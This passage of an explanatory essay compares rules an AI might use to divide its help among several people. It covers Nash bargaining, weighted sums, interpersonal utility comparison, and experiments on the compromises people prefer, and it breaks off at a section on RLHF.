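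They distinguish three ways of handling a plan that will look worse later. We can apply these to the earlier case of Ana and Ben, who can toss a coin for all 100 hours or take 40 hours each. The Nash product favours the toss. Suppose Ana wins the 100 hours and the AI can still switch to 40 each. Switching would raise the product of the hours they actually receive from 0 to 1,600.

- A myopic AI tosses the coin and then switches.
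- A sophisticated AI predicts that it would switch, so it doesn't bother with the coin and gives them 40 hours each from the start.
- A resolute AI tosses the coin and gives Ana her 100 hours.

Only the resolute AI gives Ana and Ben the 50 expected hours that both prefer. An AI that maximised the equal-weight sum would have no reason to switch after the toss, because 100 hours in total is more than 80 both before and after it.

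Bradley and Stefansson argue that being resolute can also be sophisticated. On their view, a chance is worth something to the person who has it, apart from what it leads to, and backing out after a coin toss would destroy that benefit. So the AI has a reason to keep its plan when it has to act. Their own example makes this harder to accept. A decision-maker can give a good to one person, or accept a small loss to toss a coin that decides which of two others gets it. After the toss, giving the good to the first person would be slightly better than giving it to the winner, but on their view the decision-maker may still give it to the winner.

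Even if a lost chance is worth nothing to Ben, there is still a reason to want an AI that keeps its word. Ana and Ben both agreed to the toss, and if they had thought the AI would back out, each could have expected only 40 hours instead of 50.

### When people expect different things

The weighted sum has stayed consistent so far because Ana and Ben agreed about every probability. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied what happens when people disagree about probabilities. His examples were two countries and a couple buying a household robot. Each pair must agree on one policy for a machine that will act for both.

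In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. They disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors, which has no bearing on who should eat it. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. One possible policy gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it to splitting the cake, which gives each of them 20.

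No robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights will carry out this policy.

| Alice's share of the weight | The robot's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Above ⅔ | Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly one third or two thirds, two choices tie, and Critch shows that the robot can't match the bet even by breaking the tie according to colour. Whatever the weights, at least one of the two people does worse than the 27 that each expects from the bet.

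The policy Alice and Bob want requires their weights to change. Each person starts with a weight of ½, which is multiplied by the probability they gave to what the robot saw. After a red tint, Alice's weight is 0.45 and Bob's is 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 10, so she gets it all. After a green tint, Bob gets the whole cake.

Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for the other, works like this. Because the machine can randomise, any such policy maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated using that person's own beliefs. Alice's expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by her probabilities. So in the part of the policy that deals with a red tint, her utility is multiplied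 by her original weight times the 90% she gave to red, and Bob's by his original weight times his 10%. The original weights are fixed when they sign the agreement, but the machine's later calculations have to use the shifted ones.

If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so the choices are the same as with Harsanyi's fixed weights. The weighted sum's advantage over the Nash solution therefore depends on people agreeing about probabilities. When they disagree, an AI that follows either rule has to remember what was settled at the start. The Nash solution also chooses the bet when applied to the whole policy, with a product of 27 × 27 = 729 against 400 for an equal split, but it splits the cake when applied after the robot has seen it.

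Critch notes that the arithmetic is the same as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. The machine acts as if it began unsure whether Alice or Bob was right about both the world and what matters, and then looked for evidence. But a red tint is not evidence of whose wishes deserve more weight. Priority shifts because each person agreed to lose some if their predictions proved wrong, in return for what they expected to gain if they were right.

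It is doubtful whether an AI should honour bets like this, because Alice and Bob can't both be right about the tint. They agree to the bet because each expects to win, like two people agreeing to a duel. Whatever colour the robot sees, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while half a cake each would have given them 40 in total. An AI that used its own probabilities and equal weights would split the cake, but Alice and Bob would each have complained beforehand that this lost them 7 units of expected utility.

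The shift in weight grows with the number of observations. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 60% to each thing the AI goes on to observe, and Bob gives it 40%. If they start with equal weight, then after ten observations Alice's weight is about 58 times Bob's, and Bob has less than 2% of the total. Bob accepted this because he expected his own weight to grow. That will be little comfort to someone who started out badly informed and now has almost no influence over a system that was supposed to serve them too.

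Critch's theorem also assumes that each person knows exactly what the other believes and has already taken it into account, so it covers only disagreements that remain after full discussion. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she would do better to learn it than to bet against him, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. He leaves open how to stop people from misreporting their beliefs or exaggerating how well they would do without a deal.

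### Bargaining once and keeping the bargain

The natural way to make the Nash solution consistent is to bargain once, over a policy that covers every future decision, and then follow it. In the two-day problem this raises each person's total from 8 to 10. It also resolves the mother's difficulty, since her plan already includes what to do after each result. The AI doesn't have to calculate products every day. In the two-day problem, the equalising weights for the whole policy are 1/10 for each person, and an AI that maximises a sum with those weights each day will carry out the policy.

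The weights do not always determine a single choice. In the original problem, they make every split of the week equally good, so the AI also has to remember that it promised 50 hours each. The same problem arises with Critch's shifting weights, under which a whole range of policies may be optimal even though Alice and Bob agreed on one of them. Critch suggests altering their utilities very slightly so that only one policy is best, but someone would still have to choose the alteration.

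A bigger drawback is that the plan requires people to accept losses first and trust the AI to make up for them later. Ben takes 1 on day one because he expects 9 on day two. If the operator may replace the system overnight, Ben can expect more from this plan than from 4 a day only if the chance that day two goes ahead is more than 60%. At a 50% chance, he would expect 5.5 from the plan and 6 from the equal daily bargains.

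The losers will also ask for a new deal. In the case where Ben might be able to use only 10 hours, the plan gives him 90 if the coin lands tails, even though Ana could use the hours just as well. She gets 40 fewer hours than under an even split, to compensate Ben for a misfortune that didn't happen. Trautmann and Wakker expect people to judge a plan by its process before chance has decided the outcome, and by its result afterwards. They point out that organisations can hold people to a fair process. A contract can keep employees on a team when a colleague gets the more attractive project, as long as everyone does well enough over the long run. An AI could be good at holding people to a plan, because complaints won't sway it unless someone has designed it to respond to them, but anyone who can change its instructions can break the promise.

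Bargaining before the coin lands also favours Ben, while bargaining afterwards favours Ana, so a rule of bargaining once isn't neutral about who benefits until someone has set the date. One response is to treat Ana if the coin lands heads and Ana if it lands tails as two separate parties, and do the same with Ben. This makes sense if Ana doesn't care how she would have fared had the coin landed the other way. The product then has four terms, two for each side of the coin, and the AI gives the same answers as if it had waited, so neither person loses out because of something that didn't happen. But when the coin chooses between the options of day one and those of day two, the same change cuts what Ana and Ben each expect from 5 back to 4.3.

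Most AI systems can't make a complete plan, because nobody can list in advance every request that thousands of users will make. A simpler substitute is to keep a record of what each person has received and, at each decision, maximise the product of everyone's totals, including what the decision would add. This doesn't find the best plan in the two-day problem. On day one the record is empty, so the AI takes the equal plan, as the daily Nash solution does. On day two it takes the lopsided plan, because 5 × 13 is 65 and 8 × 8 is 64, so Ana ends up with 5 and Ben with 13. Keeping a record does remove most of the need for coin tosses, because an AI with time for only one task a week can do Ana's this week and Ben's the next.

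Records also cause trouble when people join at different times. Suppose Ana has had 900 hours of help when Ben arrives with none, and an hour is worth the same to both. The product of their totals is highest if Ben gets all the help until he has caught up, which takes nine weeks at 100 hours a week. Resetting everyone's record to zero when a new person joins avoids this, but then Ana loses credit for anything she gave up earlier on the promise of a later return. With fixed weights, the AI needs no record and Ben's arrival doesn't erase anyone's credit, but someone has to set his weight when he arrives.

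## Where could a rate for comparing people's utilities come from?

Both the weighted sum and the equal-gains rule depend on how many of Ben's units are worth one of Ana's, so somebody has to set that rate. Some comparisons seem obvious. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes a man who gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region because he is sure that the child gains far more than he loses. But if a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, it is harder to explain what makes him right, because Ana's preferences form one ranking, Ben's form another, and nothing obvious connects the two.

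Harsanyi looked for the rate in what fully informed people would agree on, while the economist Ken Binmore looks for it in the history of how people have shared things.

### Reading a rate off one person's preferences

Harsanyi's impartial observer has preferences between being Ana in one situation and being Ben in another. Philosophers usually call these *extended preferences*, and Binmore calls them *empathetic preferences*. To see how they produce a rate, suppose the observer is Cleo, who has no stake in how the AI divides its 100 hours.

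Suppose also that Cleo agrees with the first observer, on whose scale the 100 hours added 0.8 to Ben's life and 0.2 to Ana's. Ben gets 300 of his own units from those hours and Ana gets 100 of hers, so Cleo counts one of Ben's units as about 1.33 of Ana's.

So far this rate is only Cleo's opinion. Harsanyi assumed that everyone would give the same answers if they were rational and knew all the facts, so there would be only one rate. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014) calls this assumption the Convergence premise and rejects it. Harsanyi also assumed that a scale built from lotteries measures how much better one life is than another, which Sen disputed.

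Harsanyi argued for Convergence on the grounds that people's tastes have causes, such as their genes and upbringing. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thought they disagree only because the descriptions of the lives leave out what causes each taste. If we added those causes, he claimed, both people would rank the lives in the same way.

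Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains the mistake in this argument. Greaves and Lederman use an example from his later work. Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil values money more than understanding. Olga's upbringing makes her prefer an academic's life, with an academic's upbringing and tastes, to a banker's life, with a banker's upbringing and tastes. Neil prefers the reverse. However many causes we include in the descriptions of the two lives, Olga's own upbringing still affects how she judges them.

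The forum post *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* reports a related objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. We know roughly how people's circumstances produce their preferences, but comparing their utilities would require laws that connect those preferences and circumstances to some impersonal measure. He sees no possible evidence for such laws.

### Imagining another life, or caring about it

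Adler also objects that Harsanyi expected Cleo to form her preferences by imagining that she had all of another person's attributes, when some of them are impossible for her to have. In Adler's example, Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Arguably, nobody born in the first century BC could have been Sue Dean. We could leave out the impossible attributes, but they might be part of what made Cleopatra's life good or bad.

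Greaves and Lederman think this problem is solvable. A sick person can prefer to be well even if she knows she won't recover, so Sue can prefer being Cleopatra even though she knows she is Sue. Adler replies that Sue would then be judging a fiction, and what people like in fiction differs from what they want in life. She might prefer a story in which she becomes an addict and dies violently at 50 to one in which she is a contented accountant, because the first is more dramatic.

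Even if Sue can imagine these lives, her preference may not be about well-being. Suppose five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. Although the richest person is better off, someone who cares equally about all five doesn't mind whether she is the richest or the poorest, because the same five incomes exist either way.

Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two outcomes for Ben, Cleo considers which she would prefer if she cared only about Ben. She can't care only about Ben and only about Ana at the same time, so to compare Ben's life with Ana's she judges directly which of them is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that such a judgement is a belief, so relying on it defeats the purpose of basing well-being on preferences. This matters less to an AI's designer, who can ask people for their judgements whether those are beliefs or preferences.

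She would still have to combine the answers. Adler suggests the Pooling Rule, which counts one person as at least as well off as another only if every judge agrees. He admits that it might leave too many pairs of lives unranked. But the sum doesn't always need an exact rate. Suppose every judge thinks that an hour does between two and four times as much good for Ben as for Ana. The equal-weight sum gives Ben the whole week at any rate in that range. The equal-gains rule needs a more exact rate, because it gives Ana 67 hours at one end of the range and 80 at the other. If a single judge thinks that an hour does more good for Ana, the judges no longer agree on which division gives the largest sum.

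### Why agreement is hard to guarantee

Greaves and Lederman argue that extended preferences can't provide a satisfactory rate however we develop the theory. Their argument concerns Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, which requires each person to rank another person's possible lives as that other person does.

Without this principle, the combined ranking can go in a circle. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer plan X to plan Y for their own lives. But everyone would rather be Ana under Y than Ben under X, and would rather be Ben under Y than Ana under X. If we respect both what people want for themselves and what everyone agrees on, we have to rank Ana under X above Ana under Y, Ana under Y above Ben under X, Ben under X above Ben under Y, and Ben under Y above Ana under X.

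Whether the principle of acceptance holds depends on what we mean by a rational and fully informed person:

- **She knows the facts and has consistent preferences.** Olga can meet this standard and still reject Neil's ranking of his own possible lives. She may think so little of a banker's values that, if she had them, she would want them frustrated. The principle of acceptance then fails, and the theory no longer respects people's preferences about their own lives.
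- **She also never ranks a life below one that is no better.** Everyone then has to accept Neil's ranking of Neil's lives, but people can still disagree about whether Neil or Olga is better off. When two people have opposite preferences, the two lives are not comparable. One person who thinks education is bad for people is enough to stop us from saying that an educated person is better off than someone whose life is otherwise the same.
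- **Her preferences match the facts about well-being exactly.** All rational people then agree, and there is only one rate. But what Robert would prefer if he were rational now depends on whether Sarah exists, because he would have to agree with her. The account is also circular, since a life is better if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

Greaves and Lederman suggest two other sources for a rate. One is the structure of each person's own ranking, as in the formal normalisations discussed earlier. The other is to accept as a basic fact that some people want things more strongly than others, as when one of two children wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than the other does. They say few people have explored this idea, and nobody has shown how an AI could measure such a fact.

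### Rates that evolved

Binmore tries to explain the rates people already use when they share things without arguing, such as a dish at a dinner party, rather than work out which rate is correct. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he proposes that fairness evolved because people who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate in many ways and need some way of settling on one.

His theory depends on the difference between empathetic and sympathetic preferences. An empathetic preference lets Ana say whether she would rather be herself with 20 hours or Ben with 80, even if she doesn't care how many hours Ben gets. It leaves her utility function unchanged and only determines how she compares her units of utility with Ben's. If she has a sympathetic preference, she wants Ben to have more hours for his own sake, which changes her utility function. Suppose each of them gets 1 unit of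 utility from each hour of their own, and Ana also gets 0.5 from each hour Ben gets. Because of Ana's sympathy for Ben, the equal-weight sum and the Nash solution then both give him all 100 hours.

Binmore traces empathetic preferences back to food sharing. A hunter who shares today's kill is insuring himself against coming home with nothing tomorrow. To agree on terms, he has to compare being the lucky hunter with being the unlucky one. Binmore guesses that family members base these comparisons on how closely they are related, so that a full cousin, for example, counts for one eighth as much as oneself. He thinks that people later extended the habit to strangers by treating them as relatives, and that each society's culture determined how close a relative a stranger should be.

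Binmore describes the resulting rate by giving each person a positive number, called a social index. Only the ratio between Ana's index, r₁, and Ben's, r₂, matters. He thinks the rule people use with these indices depends on whether anyone can enforce an agreement.

With an outside enforcer, such as a strong leader, he follows Harsanyi and expects people to maximise

u₁/r₁ + u₂/r₂.

Without an enforcer, people keep only to agreements that nobody has a reason to break. Suppose Ana and Ben agree, before they know which of them they will be, to give all the hours to whoever gains most from them. Once Ana finds out that she is Ana, she will want to go back and bargain again, since she might turn out to be Ben. Binmore concludes that only a version of the equal-gains rule will last:

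(u₁ − d₁)/r₁ = (u₂ − d₂)/r₂.

The indices have opposite effects in the two rules. Raising Ben's index gets him less under the sum and more under equal gains.

### Why evolved rates matter when circumstances change

Binmore also thinks the indices drift. People copy neighbours who do well, so a view of who deserves what can spread if it gets its holders a better deal. He expects social evolution to keep changing the indices until the equal-gains rule chooses the Nash solution. This happens over what he calls the medium run, which is long enough for customs to change but too short for people's own tastes to. In steady circumstances, fairness therefore gives people what they would have got by bargaining.

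In the original problem, the Nash solution gives Ana 50 units and Ben 150, so Ben's index is three times Ana's. Dividing 1 by each index gives the equalising weights, up to a common factor. People now habitually apply the rate derived from the Nash solution to new problems.

This habit matters when circumstances change, because people still use the old indices. Suppose again that a software change halves the AI's speed on Ben's reports, so each hour is worth 1.5 to him instead of 3.

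| Rule after the change | Ana's hours | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Equal gains at the old rate | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Weighted sum at the old rate | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the Nash solution, Ben bears the whole loss. Under equal gains at the old rate, both lose a third of what they had. If Binmore is right, Ana and Ben will at first think it fair to share the loss, but the indices will then drift until each has 50 hours again.

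### Does the account hold up?

Binmore supports his theory with experiments in which people divide a surplus in proportion to how deserving they consider each person. This fits his equal-gains rule, but any division that gives both people something fits the rule for some pair of indices. A test would have to estimate the indices in one situation and use them to predict the division in another. The software example could serve as one, because the old rate implies 33 hours for Ana and fresh bargaining implies 50. But Binmore allows the indices to vary with context, so a defender could blame a wrong prediction on a change of context.

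He also points out that hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari, Greenland, Australia and Brazil all shared food, especially meat, very equally and tolerated no bosses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Nash solution, the equal-weight sum and the equal-gains rule all recommend equal shares when people have similar needs and each extra portion is worth less than the one before.

Other critics say that Binmore leaves out people's concern for others, which is important and systematic, even if it is often weak. They think his theory could include this concern and would then be more useful for practical questions about justice.

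Models of how preferences evolve support the idea that such concern can last. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, studies a bargaining game in which two players each demand part of a fixed amount, and both get nothing if their demands exceed it. In one version they divide 10 units and can each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Selfish players value only their own share, while fair-minded players subtract a quarter of the difference between the two shares. A fair-minded player therefore values 7.5 units at 6.25 if the other player gets 2.5. Each pair plays repeatedly and learns from experience. Torsell finds that if preferences whose holders get more units always spread faster from one generation to the next, fair-minded players take over as long as there are any at the start.

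The result depends on how quickly different pairs learn to agree and on which agreements they reach. Torsell notes that in a 2023 model by Kim and Lee, aversion to inequality evolved when players knew each other's type, but not when types were uncertain. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, warn that models of this kind usually restrict players' strategies by assuming that they always play an equilibrium for their own preferences. Torsell replaces that assumption with a learning rule, but players can still choose from only three demands.

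These models can explain why people like equal shares of a material good, but they don't provide a way to compare utilities. Two players with 5 units each have equal shares even if one needs the good more.

### Past power and what an AI can use

Even if Binmore is right about where the rates come from, they may not be good rates to act on. He describes the Nash solution as what people would agree to "using whatever bargaining power was available to them". Suppose Ana's side has long had twice the bargaining power of Ben's, and so she usually gets two thirds of the hours. She then gains 67 units and Ben gains 100, and the indices settle at 1 for her and 1.5 for him. If an AI with no stake in the matter applies the equal-gains rule with these indices, it will keep giving Ana two thirds of the hours even after her advantage has disappeared.

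Binmore accepts that a different evolutionary history would have given us a different sense of fairness. He argues on practical grounds that we should use the one we have where it helps, because people know how to apply it. Critics doubt that his theory justifies even the egalitarian policies he favours, and some argue that it could support the opposite.

His defence is reasonable when an AI needs a division that people will accept. If colleagues have a settled way of sharing work, the AI could estimate their rate from how they have shared things in the past, and that rate may be a good guide to how they will expect to share the loss from a software change. The estimate would predict what they will call fair, but it wouldn't show how much an hour helps each of them.

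The AI also couldn't take the rate from one rule and use it in another. With indices of 1 and 1.5, the equal-gains rule gives Ana two thirds of the hours, but the weighted sum gives Ben all of them, because an hour for him counts as 2 and an hour for her as 1. A designer who took the rate from people's sharing habits and used it in a utilitarian sum would reverse the advantage the habit gave Ana.

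An evolved rate is also of little use among people with no shared history. Binmore compares fairness to language, which has a common deep structure but differs from one society to another. An AI with users from two societies has no neutral way to choose between their indices. Those who were never in a position to bargain, such as newcomers, may have no index or a very low one. The same goes for the digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe, if they ever have interests.

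Judgements by informed people who care about those affected are a better source for a utilitarian sum, because they are about well-being rather than past bargains. Such people will often agree that an hour spent on Ben's severe pain does more good than an hour spent on Ana's typing, and that is enough for an AI choosing between those two tasks. They are unlikely to agree on whether an hour helps Olga's research more than it helps Neil's banking, so a designer who uses a weighted sum there would have to choose the rate herself.

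## Which compromises do people themselves prefer?

A designer who can't get a rate for comparing one person's gains with another's from theory or custom can still ask people which compromise they would choose. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) noted that philosophers and economists usually test rules like these against their own intuitions about a few invented cases. Moore et al. instead generated thousands of small problems by computer, looked for ones where the Nash product and the sum favour different options, and asked members of the public about a sample of them.

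### Three groups and three proposals

In each problem, participants picked the "best compromise" among a local health department's three proposals, each of which helped three groups of 33 people by different amounts. The benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or extra years of life. In the main set of problems, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units.

In one problem, a proposal makes a medical visit $1 cheaper for the first group and $101 cheaper for the other two, and another makes it $51 cheaper for all three groups. The unequal proposal has the larger total savings ($203 against $153), and the equal one has the larger product of savings (132,651 against 10,201). The third proposal is worse than both on either measure.

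Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts. One chart used stacked bars, with a proposal's total area showing the sum of the groups' benefits. The other used boxes, with the side lengths showing each group's benefit and the volume showing their product. Each condition had 102 participants, who each answered four problems.

| Charts | Chose the Nash option (of 216) | Chose the sum's option (of 216) | Chose the third proposal (of 216) | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed (of 132) |
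|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 | 56 |
| Areas, showing the sum | 165 | 26 | 25 | 97 |
| Volumes, showing the product | 145 | 38 | 33 | 85 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 | 100 |

If people chose at random, each option would get about 72 of the 216 answers. People chose the Nash option much more often than that in every condition, and the option that maximized the sum much less often. The charts can't have caused this by steering people towards the rule they illustrated, because the Nash option was most popular among people who saw only the chart of the sum.

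The answers without charts are hard to interpret. When one proposal had both the largest total and the largest product, people picked it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the two rules favored different proposals, people picked the Nash option, which has the largest product, 54% of the time. It would be odd for people who were multiplying to choose that option more often when it didn't also have the largest total. They may have used a simpler habit, such as looking for a proposal that treats everyone alike. Moore and colleagues don't think people multiply in their heads either, and they leave open how people make these choices.

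### How many of the conflicts were real?

Moore and colleagues also compared the Nash product with a sum that includes a penalty for inequality, adapted from a 1999 model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. This formula differs from the family of formulas that runs from the sum through the Nash product to the minimum. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the size of the penalty. At 0 the rule is the plain sum, and at 1 only the gaps between the groups matter.

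A reanalysis of the answers from people who had seen the area chart compared the Nash product with the sum of benefits minus a penalty for inequality, using eleven different weights for the penalty. Whenever the two rules favoured different proposals, more people chose the Nash option. But at weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the rules favoured the same proposal in all 28 problems. The experiment therefore can't distinguish people who care about the product from people who add up benefits and moderately dislike inequality.

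The reanalysis also shows that many of the conflicts between the plain sum and the Nash product were only ties. A weight of just 0.1 removed the disagreement in ten of the 18 problems where the two seemed to conflict. When every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, unequal totals differ by at least 50, and by the paper's formula a weight of 0.1 is too small to reverse a gap that large. The competing proposals in those ten problems must therefore have had equal totals. In one example printed in the paper, one proposal saves one group 101 days of waiting and the others 1 day each, and another saves one group 1 day and the others 51 each. Both add up to 103. Someone who simply adds can choose either, so choosing the Nash option there is no evidence against adding.

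That leaves eight problems in which the sum and the Nash product favored different options. Because only three benefits were possible, all eight have the same form as the example about the cost of a visit, with 1, 101 and 101 against 51 each. The main result is therefore much narrower than one would expect from 216 answers. However, Moore and colleagues found the same trend in a second set of problems, where benefits could be anywhere from 1 to 101 and exact ties are rare.

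The minimum rule, which helps the worst-off group as much as possible, also lost to the Nash product. In the main set of problems, any proposal that gives every group at least 51 has a larger product than any proposal that gives some group 1, so the minimum rule can tie with the Nash product but never conflict with it. Only the second set can test the two rules against each other properly, because its benefits are more varied. For example, suppose one proposal gives the groups 20, 100 and 100, and another gives them 25, 30 and 30. The minimum rule picks the second, and the Nash product picks the first. The sum also picks the first, so a preference for the first proposal in a case like this supports adding the benefits as much as it supports the Nash product.

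### Days and dollars are not utilities

The study's most important limit is that it measured benefits in days, minutes, dollars and years. A utilitarian adds up how much good these do, and an extra day or dollar may do less good for someone who has already gained many. A utilitarian who thinks the value of a benefit grows with its logarithm would make exactly the same choices as someone who uses the Nash product, because adding the logarithms of quantities ranks options in the same order as multiplying the quantities.

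The value doesn't have to level off that quickly. In the example about the cost of a visit, adding favours the equal proposal whenever going from 1 to 51 is worth more than twice as much as going from 51 to 101. Square roots narrowly meet this condition, giving totals of 21.4 for the equal proposal and 21.1 for the unequal one.

This explanation is more plausible for years of life than for dollars. The first fifty extra years of life could easily be worth more than twice as much as the next fifty. The first $50 off a medical bill is probably not worth more than twice as much as the second $50, except to people who are short of money. Comparing answers about years with answers about dollars would help separate the two explanations, but Moore and colleagues pooled the four quantities.

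The problems also don't test scale invariance, the feature that most clearly separates the Nash solution from the sum. All three groups received the same kind of benefit in the same unit, so participants could treat a dollar for one group as equal to a dollar for another. To test it, the experimenters would have to say that each day of waiting is three times as painful for one group, then see whether people changed their choice, as a utilitarian might. The older survey questions about dividing grapefruit between Jones and Smith come closer to such a test, because they describe one man as needing more than the other.

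The wording may have mattered too, since people looking for the "best compromise" may give more weight to balance than people looking for the proposal that does the most good. Participants also knew how much each group would gain, but not how well off it was to begin with.

The participants were all US adults who had completed at least 10,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They also had to pass a test on reading the charts, which only 646 of 3,239 people did. The results may not hold for people in other countries or for Americans who find such charts confusing.

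### How often the rules disagree

Moore and colleagues also applied both rules to three existing datasets to estimate how often the choice of rule matters in practice. In the Value Kaleidoscope data, for example, a language model lists the values, such as loyalty or honesty, that bear on an everyday dilemma, and scores how relevant each one is and how strongly it supports or opposes the action. Moore and colleagues treated each value as a group, with its relevance as the group's size and its support as the group's benefit.

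The rules gave different answers in about 1% of cases in the NLPositionality data, which collects moral judgements from people of different backgrounds, and in 0.7% of cases in the Moral Machine data on dilemmas for self-driving cars. The paper reports 15% for Value Kaleidoscope, but the counts beside that figure, 1,521 disagreements in 98,694 cases, give 1.5%, so either the percentage or the counts must be wrong.

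Moore and colleagues call these ballpark figures because the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which benefit values are possible. In the problems they generated, the rules disagreed 0.8% of the time when benefits could only be 1, 51 or 101, and 17% of the time when they could be anything from 1 to 101. Even a rate of 1% would affect many people if an AI made millions of decisions. Nobody knows how often the rules would disagree for an assistant that divides its time among its users.

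They also gave the health-department problems to the language models of the time. In each condition, a 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the Nash option in 60 to 67 of 72 answers and never chose the utilitarian option. But when both rules favoured the same option, it chose that option in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers. This was clearly better than guessing only when the prompt explained how to compare volumes. Models have changed too much since then for these results to show what a current one would choose.

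### When people bargain for themselves

Moore and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that compared the Nash product with the sum. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, had students bargain for lottery tickets, each of which added one percentage point to their chance of winning $10. Two players made their demands at the same time. If the demands were compatible, each player got what they had asked for. Otherwise, both usually got nothing.

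The game favoured one role over the other, so the solutions differed widely. The equal-gains solution gave each player 4.1 tickets. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave the first player 6.8 and the second 3.4, the Nash solution gave them 8.4 and 2.9, and the utilitarian solution gave them 9.9 and 2.1.

Each group of twelve students first played ten practice rounds against computer opponents whose demands moved gradually towards one of these four solutions. They then played 40 rounds against each other. All four kinds of practice got students to start near the intended solution, although the utilitarian solution was the hardest to teach. Groups that had practised towards the Nash solution were still very close to it at the end. Groups that had practised towards the utilitarian or equal-gains solution moved well away from it, towards the Nash solution.

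This result reflects incentives more than moral judgement. Because demands slightly over the limit had some chance of success, players had a reason to change their demands unless they were already near the Nash solution, and the typical student learned to exploit very small differences in expected winnings. The students drifted away from the utilitarian solution even though it would have been better for all of them. They swapped roles throughout, so each would have averaged 6 tickets a round if everyone had kept to it, compared with 5.65 at the Nash solution.

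Afterwards, Binmore and his co-workers asked the students what a fair division would be. A group's median answer was usually close to what its members had been demanding at the end of the game, and this explained 73% of the variation between groups but only 14% of the variation between individuals. Only 89 of the 252 students thought that people in this situation ought to "play fair" rather than use their bargaining power.

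These answers fit Binmore's theory that people come to regard what they usually get as fair. They also make surveys a less reliable guide to what an AI should do. If half an hour of play can change what a group calls fair, people who have worked with a Nash-based assistant for a year might approve of its divisions mainly because they are used to them.

### Choosing without knowing your place

In other experiments, people choose a distribution before they know which position in it they will have, as Harsanyi and Rawls imagined. Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, distinguish this kind of impartiality from that of an outsider who decides for others, as Moore and colleagues' participants did.

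In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) describe the best-known of these experiments, which they began with Cheryl Eavey. Groups were able to agree on a principle for distributing income, and they overwhelmingly chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Few wanted simply to maximise the lowest income. Researchers in Poland replicated the first experiments. In Wolf and Lenger's *Choosing Inequality* (2013), participants who voted on rules of distribution similarly tended to accept stark inequality as long as there was a strong income floor.

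Maximising the sum subject to a floor would also explain the choices people made in the eight real conflicts among the health-department problems. Any floor above 1 and no higher than 51 rules out the proposal that gives one group only 1 but allows the one that gives every group 51. To separate this rule from the Nash product, an experimenter could ask people to choose between a proposal that gives three groups 20, 100 and 100 and one that gives each group 60. With a floor of 20, both proposals are allowed and the first has the larger total (220 against 180), but the second has the larger Nash product (216,000 against 200,000).

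Bruner, in *Decisions behind the veil*, observed wide support for maximising the total. Participants also supported fair equality of opportunity, Rawls's principle that equally able and motivated people should have the same chances in life, but gave it second place. The main alternative to maximising the total was Rawls's rule about the worst-off, so the result is evidence against that rule but provides little evidence about the Nash product, even though it seems to be the opposite of what Moore and colleagues found.

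Choices made behind a veil of ignorance also reflect both fairness and caution. Someone who votes for an income floor may care about the poor or may want insurance against becoming poor. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* separates these motives in a laboratory experiment. People chose more equal distributions behind the veil than when they knew their own positions, but only a minority gave priority to the worst-off position. Men chose equality mostly as insurance, while women also valued it for its own sake. An AI that copied these choices would treat some people's caution about risk as a view about fairness.

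Results in this field depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the choice. In the online surveys of *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (2021), ordinary people supported maximising the position of the worst-off, though their reasons were neither Rawls's nor Harsanyi's. Bruner and Lindauer, in *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, call it a rather robust finding that the exact circumstances of choice affect which arrangements people endorse almost unanimously. A designer who wants users to accept an AI's compromises would therefore learn more by asking them about the decisions the AI will make for them than by relying on majority preferences in someone else's experiment.

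## What do current training methods do when people disagree?

Developers of language models already train them on many people's preferences between answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF doesn't require developers to choose between a weighted sum and a Nash product, but the trained model still reflects some way of resolving people's disagreements.

### One reward for everybody

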